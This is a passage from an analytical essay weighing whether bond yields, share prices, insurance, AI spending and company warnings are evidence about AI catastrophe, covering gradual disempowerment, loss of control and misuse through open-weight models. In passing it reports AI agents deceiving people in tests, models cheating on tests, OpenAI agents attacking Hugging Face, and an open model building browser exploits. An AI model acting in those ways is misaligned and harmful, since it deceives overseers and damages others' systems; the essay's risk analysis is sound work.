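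The part about extinction is harder to test because humanity has never gone extinct. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment led people in Malawi to expect longer lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early in life that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which is usually fatal by about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This is reasonable evidence that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but it doesn't show that they would respond the same way to a disputed forecast about everyone's death.

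### What happened to bonds when new models came out

Oil prices, wars and central banks also affect interest rates. To isolate the effect of AI, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how US government bond yields changed from a few weeks before major AI models were released to a few weeks after. A bond's yield is the return it offers a buyer who holds it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The paper's July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

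Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If faster AI progress means either an economic boom or extinction, they should have risen. OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026) quotes the researchers as "very, very surprised".

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this could be chance by drawing thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. If the releases had no connection with yields, a change as large as the real one would appear only about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on either side of a release. The result for 30 days on either side is much less convincing, because a change that large would appear about 13% of the time.

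The paper also divides the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, where a fall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time over the shorter period and 4% over the longer one. Yields did not rise after the other 13 releases, although they should have if investors had applied the same reasoning in reverse.

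On a literal reading of the formula, good news about AI made investors expect lower growth or a lower chance of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that if growth expectations stayed the same, each release would have had to lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases the drop totals 2.9 points, so the yearly chance investors started with must have been at least 2.9%. But the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, which is too low to include a risk that large.

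Comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds gives another reason for doubt. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its chance should affect both prices by the same proportion. But around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, so something besides the chance of extinction must also have changed, perhaps expectations about inflation.

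Several economists have proposed explanations that don't require investors to be pessimistic about growth. In Caleb Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The formula above would give a rate of 12%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI enriches people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds gain little and may fear for their wages. Alternatively, most of the gains may go to wealthy people, who save a large part of them and so push up bond prices.

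Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection that AI might enrich only a small elite. They replied that interest rates would still rise, because wealthy investors influence rates the most and an elite expecting to become very rich would want to spend early. Maresca's model is a problem for this reply because the people who get rich in it are not the ones whose saving determines the safe rate.

Lustig, Kung and Paron also dispute the gloomy reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They argue that faster growth would bring in more tax, which would make US government debt safer and so lower its yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, since the cost of insuring against a US default barely changed around the releases.

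Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of models that only their developers can run, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Perhaps investors expect the benefits of downloadable models to spread more widely. Whatever the reason, yields don't measure a single belief about how powerful AI will become.

Andrews and Farboodi take their results as evidence that investors think AI could affect the whole economy. That seems fair, but the results barely help us estimate how likely investors think extinction is.

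### The high yields of 2026

A Reuters columnist attributes part of the rise in yields in 2026 to an oil shock connected with Iran and the inflation that followed. The yield on an ordinary bond includes compensation for expected inflation, so it can rise even if the real rate doesn't. This is a more ordinary explanation than the one someone who accepts the original argument might give, that investors now expect a boom or a catastrophe.

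AI can also raise real rates without anyone fearing extinction, because building data centres requires money. The same columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend $7.6 trillion on AI over five years, and *AI and the global economy*, from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the investment as increasingly debt-financed. Companies competing for loans push up interest rates even if the data centres turn out to be a waste of money. The columnist thinks expectations of higher productivity have also contributed, which would fit the hopeful half of Chow and colleagues' argument.

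### Can anyone bet on extinction?

Financial prices contain information partly because people can profit by trading on what they know. For example, a trader who correctly predicts a poor harvest can buy wheat and sell it later at a higher price. Traders have less incentive to bet on human extinction, because they would not be alive to collect the profit if they were right.

Chow and colleagues reply that she could make money earlier by betting that interest rates will rise. Suppose a bond will pay $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. At a real rate of 1.6%, it costs about $62 today. The trader borrows the bond and sells it. If other investors then come to believe that the chance of extinction is 5% a year, the rate rises to 6.6% and the bond's price falls to about $15. She buys it back, returns it to the lender and keeps about $47, minus her costs.

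This bet pays off for her only if other people come to fear extinction while she still has time to enjoy the money. If Yudkowsky is right that the economy will look normal until everyone suddenly dies, she never gets paid.

The bet is also hard to hold for long. If the rate first fell to 0.6%, the bond's price would rise to about $84, and the trader's broker would immediately demand more than $20 from her. She might run out of money years before other investors agreed with her. Yields tended to fall around the releases that made AI progress look faster, so someone who had made this bet before each one would probably have lost money overall.

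Chow and colleagues suggest a simpler way to act on the same belief, by borrowing cheaply now and spending the money, for example on AI safety research. This works for a rich philanthropist who can borrow at close to the government's rate. Most people pay much higher rates and have to start repaying within a month, so someone who expects the world to end in 15 years would make 15 years of payments first.

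These obstacles matter less to someone who expects a boom, because she will be alive to collect her profits. Low interest rates are therefore probably better evidence against a coming boom than against coming extinction, even though the formula treats the two alike.

Even a trader who can afford the bet has to know that it is worth making. Chow and colleagues think we should start by assuming that markets are well informed. They estimate that if markets were wrong about AI, traders could make at least $1 trillion from US government bonds alone, and it would be surprising if nobody had tried. But investors can be wrong about much simpler things, such as a company's current revenue. In September 2026, some of them overestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue by $20 billion.

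How much low interest rates should reassure us depends mainly on how likely investors would be to recognise the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large risk of extinction is less than ten years away in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. If investors would recognise it and push up rates in 90 of those 100, rates stay low in only 10. If rates also stay low in 855 of the 900 safer worlds, then seeing low rates reduces the estimated probability that we are in a dangerous world from 10% to about 1%. But if investors would recognise the danger in only 30 of the 100 worlds, the estimate falls only to about 7.6%. Chow and colleagues describe their argument as one model among several that people should consider.

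### Share prices and insurance

Share prices react visibly to news about AI, but a high price for AI shares is compatible with a serious risk of extinction, whether or not the shares are overpriced. Suppose an AI company's share costs $100 and will be worth $150 next year if humanity survives. Even with a 10% chance of extinction, it is worth $135 on average. Keeping the $100 in cash would not protect the buyer, because cash would also be worthless if humanity went extinct. Someone choosing between the two can therefore ignore extinction and ask only which will be worth more if people survive.

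Chow and colleagues give further reasons to distrust share prices. A government might seize a company that built extremely powerful AI, so its shareholders might not get the profits. Faster growth could even lower share prices, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 weakened another of their objections, that some leading developers were not on the stock market.

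In that sale, investors paid a high price for shares that came with an extreme warning. Anthropic's prospectus says its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors still reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were available, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. They could have bought the shares even if they believed the warning.

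Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $15 billion, and other people bear the rest. The company's share price could be high even if everyone agreed about the danger.

Insurance could in principle correct this, because an insurer that had to pay for the damage would charge the company for the risk. But National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough money or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all.

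Insurers were already cautious about much smaller losses. *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, The Decoder's summary of an October 2025 Financial Times report, puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at about $300 million, far less than it might need for pending lawsuits. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law.

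Insurers can be this cautious without expecting a catastrophe. They have few past AI losses on which to base a price, and one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer with $50 billion can't honour a promise to pay $1 trillion, however unlikely the claim. Insurers would pay nothing for extinction itself, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

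## Which catastrophes depend on AI paying its way

Market prices are little help in estimating the chance of extinction. But some routes to catastrophe require employers and governments to find AI worth using for years before anything goes badly wrong. Others require only one capable model and someone to pay for the electricity. A commercial failure can therefore be strong evidence against the first kind of threat but almost no evidence against the second.

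### Losing influence by being replaced

Gradual disempowerment is the threat that depends most on AI being good at paid work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these institutions also need people to do the work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need may protect us more than votes do. We overlook this need because every society so far has had it.

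For over a century, about 60% of national output in the United States has gone to paying workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and most consumers can spend because they have jobs. If AI did those jobs better and more cheaply, the money would go to the AI's owners, and companies would have less reason to make what the former workers wanted. A company that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose business to one that didn't. Young people would also hesitate to train for years in a profession that AI was about to take over, so human skills might decline before AI had fully replaced workers.

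Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. Some states that get most of their revenue from oil can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position, and if it also used AI for policing, it might be able to break up protests before they grew.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology going without many human followers. Someone who gets their news, advice and companionship from AI also has fewer chances to influence what other people think.

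Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. People might remain rich for a long time while losing their influence, and the economy would look healthy by the usual measures. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities.

### What failure would show about disempowerment

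At almost every step of this argument, someone has to decide that AI is better value than a person. If businesses tried AI for the next ten years and kept concluding that it wasn't, the process it describes would hardly have begun.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance of gradual disempowerment within 20 years. They also think the chance that customers will see no real return on AI for the next ten years is 5% if disempowerment is coming and 40% if it isn't. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, disempowerment is coming in 100, and customers see no return in 5 of those and in 360 of the other 900. Ten years without a return would therefore cut the estimate from 10% to about 1.4%. A stock market crash could be over in two years, which is a much shorter failure.

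For commercial failure to slow disempowerment, AI also has to be unprofitable for the customers who use it. A developer that sells AI below cost is subsidizing customers who replace workers with it, so the developer's losses could speed up disempowerment.

Some parts of the argument could still hold even if customers earned no return on AI. A lonely person can talk to an AI companion without making any business more productive, and a government may buy AI surveillance that never pays for itself. But people who still had their jobs would keep much of their power to resist, since they could strike or withhold their taxes.

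Rising wages wouldn't show that workers were safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching more specific measures, such as labour's share of output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. If labour's share stayed near 60% while AI became much more capable, that would count against their argument.

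The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The scenarios include feedback that makes things worse, such as companies using their profits to lobby for more automation, but leave out feedback that would slow the slide. People form opinions about a technology and organise against it, often before its main effects arrive.

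Some sign of this came in November 2026, when the US elections included many local ballot measures restricting data centres. An analyst quoted in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) took the measures as evidence that voters dislike AI. At the time, most companies still couldn't find AI's effect in their earnings.

Jedlička's objection is a good reason to lower the probability. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they doubt that resistance would succeed, because companies that gained from AI would use their wealth to influence voters and governments. Resistance is more likely to succeed if people object while employers and governments still need them. The data centre votes suggest that some will object early, though blocking a nearby building is easier than turning down cheaper products every day.

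### Loss of control needs funding

A company can build a dangerous system without ever making a profit, as long as someone pays for the chips, electricity and staff. That might be an investor, a parent company with other income, or a government. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs without any paying customers. Jedlička notes that China already spends heavily on AI research, partly for military purposes.

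The big American technology companies used to pay for much of their AI spending out of their own profits. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a European Central Bank review that found most of the largest cloud companies spent more cash in 2026 than their businesses brought in, and increasingly borrowed the difference. Their lenders have to believe that larger profits are coming, so training is more exposed to a loss of confidence than it was when the companies could pay for it themselves.

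Funding matters most before a system exists. If a developer went bankrupt a week after training a dangerous model, the model would still exist, and creditors would want to sell it because it would be one of the company's most valuable assets.

Ten years without any return for customers would still be fairly good evidence against loss of control, partly because investors would lose patience and partly because a system able to keep power would probably be reliable enough to sell. The evidence against gradual disempowerment would be stronger, since a government or a very rich company could keep developing AI anyway and still lose control of it. If we assume a 20% chance of such a failure in worlds where loss of control is coming, and keep the other numbers the same, the estimated chance of loss of control falls from 10% to about 5%.

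### Misuse and models that nobody can recall

An attacker needs a capable model and a way to use it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on computers they control, so they can watch for misuse and ban customers who misuse them. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model and run it privately.

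AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, points out that once a model's weights are released, users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer can't withdraw the model. The copies will keep working even if the developer goes bankrupt. AISI also sees benefits in open models, including user privacy and some kinds of safety research.

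The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed by about four months since January on its index of general ability. For hacking, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes an October estimate of six to seven months for hacking.

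These estimates may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate it by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured gap of four months would be closer to eight. AISI also warns that its results cover only hacking and don't show how far behind open models are in other fields, such as biology.

For misuse, what the available models can already do matters more than the difference between four months and eight. In another study on Epoch AI's list, researchers gave the open model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to produce working attacks on six unprotected releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 could keep doing this even if every AI company closed.

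The ten-year failure in the earlier example would therefore be only weak evidence against a catastrophe from misuse, because customers might reject AI for mistakes that an attacker can tolerate. If we put the chance of the failure at 35% in the worlds where such a catastrophe is coming and, as before, at 40% in the others, the estimated risk of the catastrophe falls only from 10% to about 9%.

### How running costs limit a threat

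A model can be capable enough to do harm and still cost too much to use on a large scale. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents were becoming cheaper or more expensive relative to the people they might replace.

Ord used a chart from METR that shows how models can complete longer tasks when more money is spent on computing. He divided the cost of a task by the number of hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a wage. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3.

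AI models cost much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on tasks that take a person two hours. An attempt at a two-hour task cost about $240, the same as paying an engineer to do it. Since GPT-5 failed at about half of these tasks, each success cost roughly twice as much as the engineer. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour.

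Ord found that models able to do longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly rates. He concluded that some of the progress on METR's chart came from spending more on computing, and that practical uses would fall further behind it. He called the evidence moderate. The chart covered only a few models, and METR had estimated some of OpenAI's prices, so the true figures for those models could be several times lower.

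Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues, in reply to a related argument of Ord's, that these costs won't last. Each of the models Ord looked at was among the best when it came out, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. For example, the cost of scoring about 27% on a difficult mathematics test fell by about two thirds between April and December 2025. If a task costs $50,000 when a model first manages it, at the fastest rate it will cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

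Epoch AI and Ord can both be right, because Ord compares the best models from different dates, while Epoch AI follows one level of ability over time. A dangerous ability might then be very expensive when it first appears and cheap two years later. Epoch AI adds that the cost may fall more slowly in real use than on tests, since small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle.

One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. At that price, a criminal with $8,500 could make about 100 attempts at similar attacks.

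| | Before | After a tenfold fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one copy's attempt | $85 | $8.50 |
| Copies the criminal can run | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that at least one succeeds, if each has a 1% chance | 63% | over 99.99% |

The last row assumes that the copies succeed or fail independently. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so if the first hundred fail because they lack a necessary skill, the next nine hundred probably will too. AISI's simulated networks also had nobody defending them. But attempts can already be cheap. AISI estimated that the same attempt cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither got as far as Opus 4.6.

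High running costs are a bigger obstacle to gradual disempowerment than to misuse. An employer compares the price of an agent with a wage, so an agent that costs $350 an hour won't replace an engineer who costs $120. That difference would matter little to a criminal who hopes to extort a million dollars. A misaligned system might have no computing costs at all if it could run copies of itself on stolen computers, though it would still need to find enough of them.

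### What a crash would change

Commercial failure is evidence about what AI can do. A crash would also affect later events, in some ways making a catastrophe more likely.

The clearest benefit of a fall in AI investment would be delay, because developers with less money for training would take longer to build more capable systems. Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting from November 2026, describes how a decline could reinforce itself. Falling share prices make it harder to raise money, so companies postpone data centres, their suppliers earn less, and investment falls again.

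In the earlier example where effective compute grew tenfold a year, AI took four years to go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. If a crash reduced growth to about 3.2 times a year, the same change would take eight years. The extra four years would lower the risk of losing control of AI if people used them well.

In *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after the disappointment over GPT-5, Anton Leicht doubted that a crash would slow AI much. He argued that investors had already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing, possibly including all the computing needed for human-level AI. This looks less certain now. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion, but whether it does depends on its ability to pay, and data-centre companies were already finding it harder to raise money that autumn.

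Bankrupt companies would also sell their chips, which would make computing cheaper for everyone else. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (December 2025) quotes Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who thinks that three-year-old chips at fire-sale prices wouldn't help new companies challenge the technology giants. He is probably right about competition, but criminals could still use old chips to run downloaded models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Cheaper computing would therefore raise the risk of misuse for a few years.

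Developers short of money would be under more pressure to skip safety testing. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal tests, and a company that needed the revenue to repay a loan might have run fewer tests or explained away the results. This pressure would raise the risk from models that developers are still building. It might ease later if several developers closed and the others no longer feared losing the race. Both effects are guesses about incentives, and it's hard to say which would be larger.

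Safety research would lose money too, because AI companies and donors who own shares in them fund some of it. Managers might well cut research that brings in no revenue before work on the next product. That would raise the risk, but the overall effect depends on how the cuts compare. If spending on more capable models fell by 80% and spending on safety by 40%, safety researchers would have a better chance of keeping up than they do now.

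A state rescue could undo much of the delay. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the US Federal Reserve would probably put huge amounts of cash into the financial system, as it did after 2008. That would support banks and markets and help lenders start lending again, but it wouldn't necessarily save any AI developer. A government might also rescue a developer directly if it thought the company mattered for national defence, and training could then continue without customers or private investors. This would raise the risk of losing control of AI, unless the government required better safety measures in return for the money.

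The United States might feel pressure to do this because a crash wouldn't hit every country equally. In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says China is less exposed because its policy focuses on using AI in factories, logistics and public services. Chinese companies also make many of the best open models, so a crash on Wall Street might not stop new ones from appearing.

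Leicht worries most about lost political attention. Many experts on AI policy earned their reputation by saying, correctly, that AI would progress faster than people expected. If the market crashed, politicians might conclude that the experts had been wrong, even if the models were still improving. Measures against catastrophic risks would suffer in particular, because support for them depends on believing that very capable AI is coming. Weakening those measures would raise every risk in this section that laws could reduce.

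He also expects a crash to encourage populist campaigns against AI. The data centre votes show that such campaigns can happen without a crash, and the analyst in The Standard's article thought they had helped to cause the fall in share prices. Restrictions on data centres would slow AI down, but they wouldn't make developers test their models more carefully. Leicht thinks a crash could have one benefit, because politicians who stopped judging AI by its latest products might pay more attention to systems that developers use only internally, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

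### Where the dot-com comparison breaks down

People often compare a possible AI crash with the dot-com crash, and the early figures look similar. According to Fakti, the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6% from its October 2026 peak by late November, compared with nearly 15% from its peak to the end of 2000. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had lost 48% from its peak, while Intel lost 60% in 2000. But the fall in 2000 was the start of a long decline, and nobody knows whether the 2026 fall is too. Nvidia also had its own troubles, as its chief executive had resigned in a scandal in November, though the board soon reinstated him.

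The internet survived the dot-com crash, and AI would probably survive one too. But the new companies that followed the dot-com crash could buy fibre-optic cable cheaply, and the cable remained useful for decades. AI chips lose most of their value within a few years and wear out quickly under heavy use, so if a recovery began five years after an AI crash, companies would have to buy most of their chips new. An AI crash could therefore delay training for longer than the dot-com crash would suggest.

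Power stations and long-distance transmission lines built for data centres would outlast a crash, and could supply other customers before serving AI again. Model weights and published research don't wear out. Someone starting again afterwards would begin with the best open models of the day, whereas the first developers began with almost nothing.

The comparison also fails because the AI systems that could take control of the future don't exist yet, and someone would have to pay to develop them. Most of what made the internet valuable already worked in 2000, and it needed more users and faster connections. A crash could delay those AI systems considerably, but it would do much less to prevent hacking with models that people have already downloaded.

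The percentages in the table come from the invented ten-year example, in which customers see no real return on AI and each threat starts at 10%.

| Threat | What it needs economically | What ten years of failure for customers shows | What a crash does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | AI that does paid work better or more cheaply than people | Strong evidence against it: 10% falls to about 1.4% | Delays it, unless cheaper computing makes AI a better bargain for employers |
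| Loss of control | Money for training, from any source | Moderate evidence against it: 10% falls to about 5% | Delays it, but may weaken testing, safety research and political support for both |
| Misuse | An able model, access to it and a modest budget | Almost nothing: 10% falls to about 9% | Slows new models, but leaves existing ones in circulation and makes them cheaper to run |

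## Whether spending, warnings and present harms are signs of catastrophe

Many people instead conclude that a catastrophe is coming, because companies are spending enormous sums on AI, some of their employees warn that it might kill everyone, and it is already harming people.

A cost of AI is a symptom of an approaching catastrophe only if the two share a cause. Nicotine stains on someone's fingers, for example, are a sign of possible lung cancer because smoking causes both, even though the stains themselves are harmless. Blisters from gardening are not a sign of cancer, because gardening doesn't cause it. A cost that helps to cause the catastrophe also meets this criterion, because whatever caused the cost is then also a cause of the catastrophe.

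A cost can meet the criterion and still be weak evidence. Like the cough in the influenza example, it might be almost as common if AI were not dangerous.

### Spending

If AI is about to become extremely capable, well-informed investors may foresee this and pay for data centres. The same capability would make a catastrophe possible. Companies may also spend because each fears that a rival will get ahead, and that fear could lead them to neglect safety. Whatever their reasons, the money buys computing power, which tends to make models more capable.

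Investors' enthusiasm is a poor guide to danger, because they have often invested heavily in technologies that threatened nobody's existence. ZNetwork's *King of Cannibal Island* finds a sequence of bubble, crash and eventual success in the South Sea Bubble, the railway manias, electrification and the dot-com boom. Investors had noticed a real innovation, but so much money arrived that nobody could tell the likely projects from the impossible ones. Given this pattern, heavy spending is fair evidence that AI will matter, but railways and electricity mattered enormously without risking human extinction.

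Some of the people supplying the money also have doubts. Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) describes major investors moving money to protect themselves in case the bubble bursts. An investor who owns AI shares and also buys protection against a crash is not showing much conviction. But she may believe AI will become extremely powerful and doubt only that profits will arrive in time to repay the loans, so her caution isn't good evidence that AI will stay weak.

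Companies can also have reasons to spend on AI even without high hopes for it. Doctorow (2025), in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, attributes the bubble to monopolists who already dominate their markets. If a company makes $100 billion a year from a search engine and sees a 10% chance that chatbots will take all of that business, it could sensibly spend up to $10 billion a year to prevent this, even if it thinks chatbots will probably achieve little.

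Spending on AI can be part of the effort to sell it. Widder and Hicks, in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, argue that manufacturers and investors try to make a new technology seem inevitable so that everyone else builds around it before finding out how well it works. Once a hospital has reorganised its records to suit an AI product, removing the product is expensive even if it disappoints. Widder and Hicks suggest that some AI promoters may have expected the hype to fail and planned to profit before it did.

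Rivalry can contribute to one kind of catastrophe, because a company afraid of losing a race may test its models less carefully. But this carelessness is dangerous only if the product can do great harm. Victorian railway companies also raced each other, and the result was usually two lines where there was only enough business for one. Signs of a race are therefore a reason to expect carelessness, but they aren't evidence that AI will become powerful.

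Spending is most strongly linked to danger through the computing power it buys, because chips work just as well when the buyer's reasons are bad. But someone who already knew how much computing power developers had, and how they used it, would learn little more about the danger from what they paid. As a rough illustration, suppose developers would spend this much in 90 of every 100 worlds where AI is dangerous, and in 75 of every 100 where it isn't. Learning about the spending would then raise the estimated probability that AI is dangerous from 10% to about 12%.

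### Do the warnings sell the product?

AI companies' warnings look like better evidence, since their employees see the systems before anyone else does. If researchers are worried because they have watched models deceive people and ignore limits, their warnings come from the same problem that would cause a catastrophe from misalignment. That connection is missing if the companies are warning us to impress investors.

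Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims and turns them into warnings. Belshaw repeats an example from Doctorow in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Mark Zuckerberg wants investors to believe that Meta is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds repeats that sales pitch, even though she means it as an attack. A Vice podcast with Vinsel applied the idea to predictions that AI will fire all the nuclear weapons.

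The argument has become more pointed now that some of the warnings come from the companies themselves. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), insiders who talk of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) also thinks the warnings advertise the technology's power. McNamee, as we saw, suspects that the industry used them to make AI look inevitable and to escape blame.

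The journalist Heather Stewart raised another possible motive in a September 2026 column, which Formosa Deportiva reposted. She thinks a few heavily indebted companies may hope the state will protect them with a "regulatory moat", for instance by imposing a pause that keeps cheaper Chinese models out. Regulation can favour large companies without anyone intending it. If safety rules cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue will hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million will close. Stewart still says that AI urgently needs regulating and that the attention to human survival may well be justified.

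Other writers think the warnings are terrible marketing. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a door-to-door salesman whose microwave cooks food perfectly but also paralyses the customer's family and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying humanity. The 2% is roughly the chance of extinction that OpenAI's Sam Altman once gave, and the 25% is the chance that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has repeatedly given of things going extremely badly.

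Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, argues that the warnings work against the companies because politicians respond by calling for hearings and pauses. The companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations, and a pause would prevent it. If the warnings are marketing, he concludes, they are "a massive failure". Even Howell (2026), who thinks the industry is close to collapse, admits in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards* that one would expect companies planning to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars to praise their products rather than run them down, though he attributes the warnings to desperation.

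Talk of upheaval from AI may attract investors even as it alienates the public. Talking Points Memo's *Can AI Even Devise Its Own Messaging Strategy?* accepts that years of such talk have damaged the industry's reputation, but still calls it an investment strategy. Venture capitalists fear missing the one company that changes everything, so a story about upheaval appeals to them even when it horrifies voters.

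Kantrowitz thought the warnings of September 2026 could spoil the coming share sales. Two months later, Anthropic made the largest public share sale on record, so the warnings evidently didn't scare investors away. Anthropic's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, which explains investors' interest at least as well as talk of extinction does.

### What a motive does to a warning

A roofer who says your roof needs replacing may be right even though she wants the job. Her motive is a reason to discount her opinion, but it doesn't affect the state of the roof, which you can check from the attic.

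We can use invented numbers to illustrate how a commercial motive weakens a warning as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous. If manufacturers gained nothing by issuing warnings, perhaps 90% of those with dangerous products would issue them, as would 20% of those with safe ones. A warning would then raise your estimate to about 33%. If warnings also attracted investors, perhaps 70% of manufacturers with safe products would issue them, with the figure for dangerous products still at 90%. A warning would then raise your estimate to only about 12.5%.

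The profit motive makes the warning much weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't bring your estimate below the 10% you started with. The warning would lower your estimate only if makers of safe products were more likely to issue warnings than makers of dangerous ones. The fact that AI companies profit from talking about extinction is therefore at most a reason to ignore what they say, not a reason to dismiss the risk.

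Companies also have the more familiar motive to claim that their products are safe. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in the tobacco and energy industries typically played down risks. An AI executive who admits to a danger may be acting against this incentive or following the newer one, and outsiders can't easily tell which, so people who don't sell AI deserve more weight. The UK AI Security Institute found agents deceiving people in its own tests, and Stephen Hawking was worried about AI in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

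Individual employees have their own incentives. The warnings of September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Kantrowitz notes that whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. But he adds that these incentives don't invalidate what they say, and he believes many people in Silicon Valley are sincerely afraid.

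Insiders who sincerely warn about AI can still be mistaken. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they make the technology. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues more specifically that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields where they expect disaster to arise. An AI researcher may know exactly how a model behaves when it cheats on a test and have no idea how difficult it is to release a virus. We should therefore trust insiders most about what their models do, less about the consequences, and least about the percentages they give for catastrophe. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account disturbing and plausible.

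### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic's prospectus is a useful case because the company wrote it to sell shares but could face lawsuits for leaving out important risks. According to People Matters, 93 of its 335 pages, or about 28%, are about risk factors. SpaceX used 38 pages out of more than 250, or at most about 15%.

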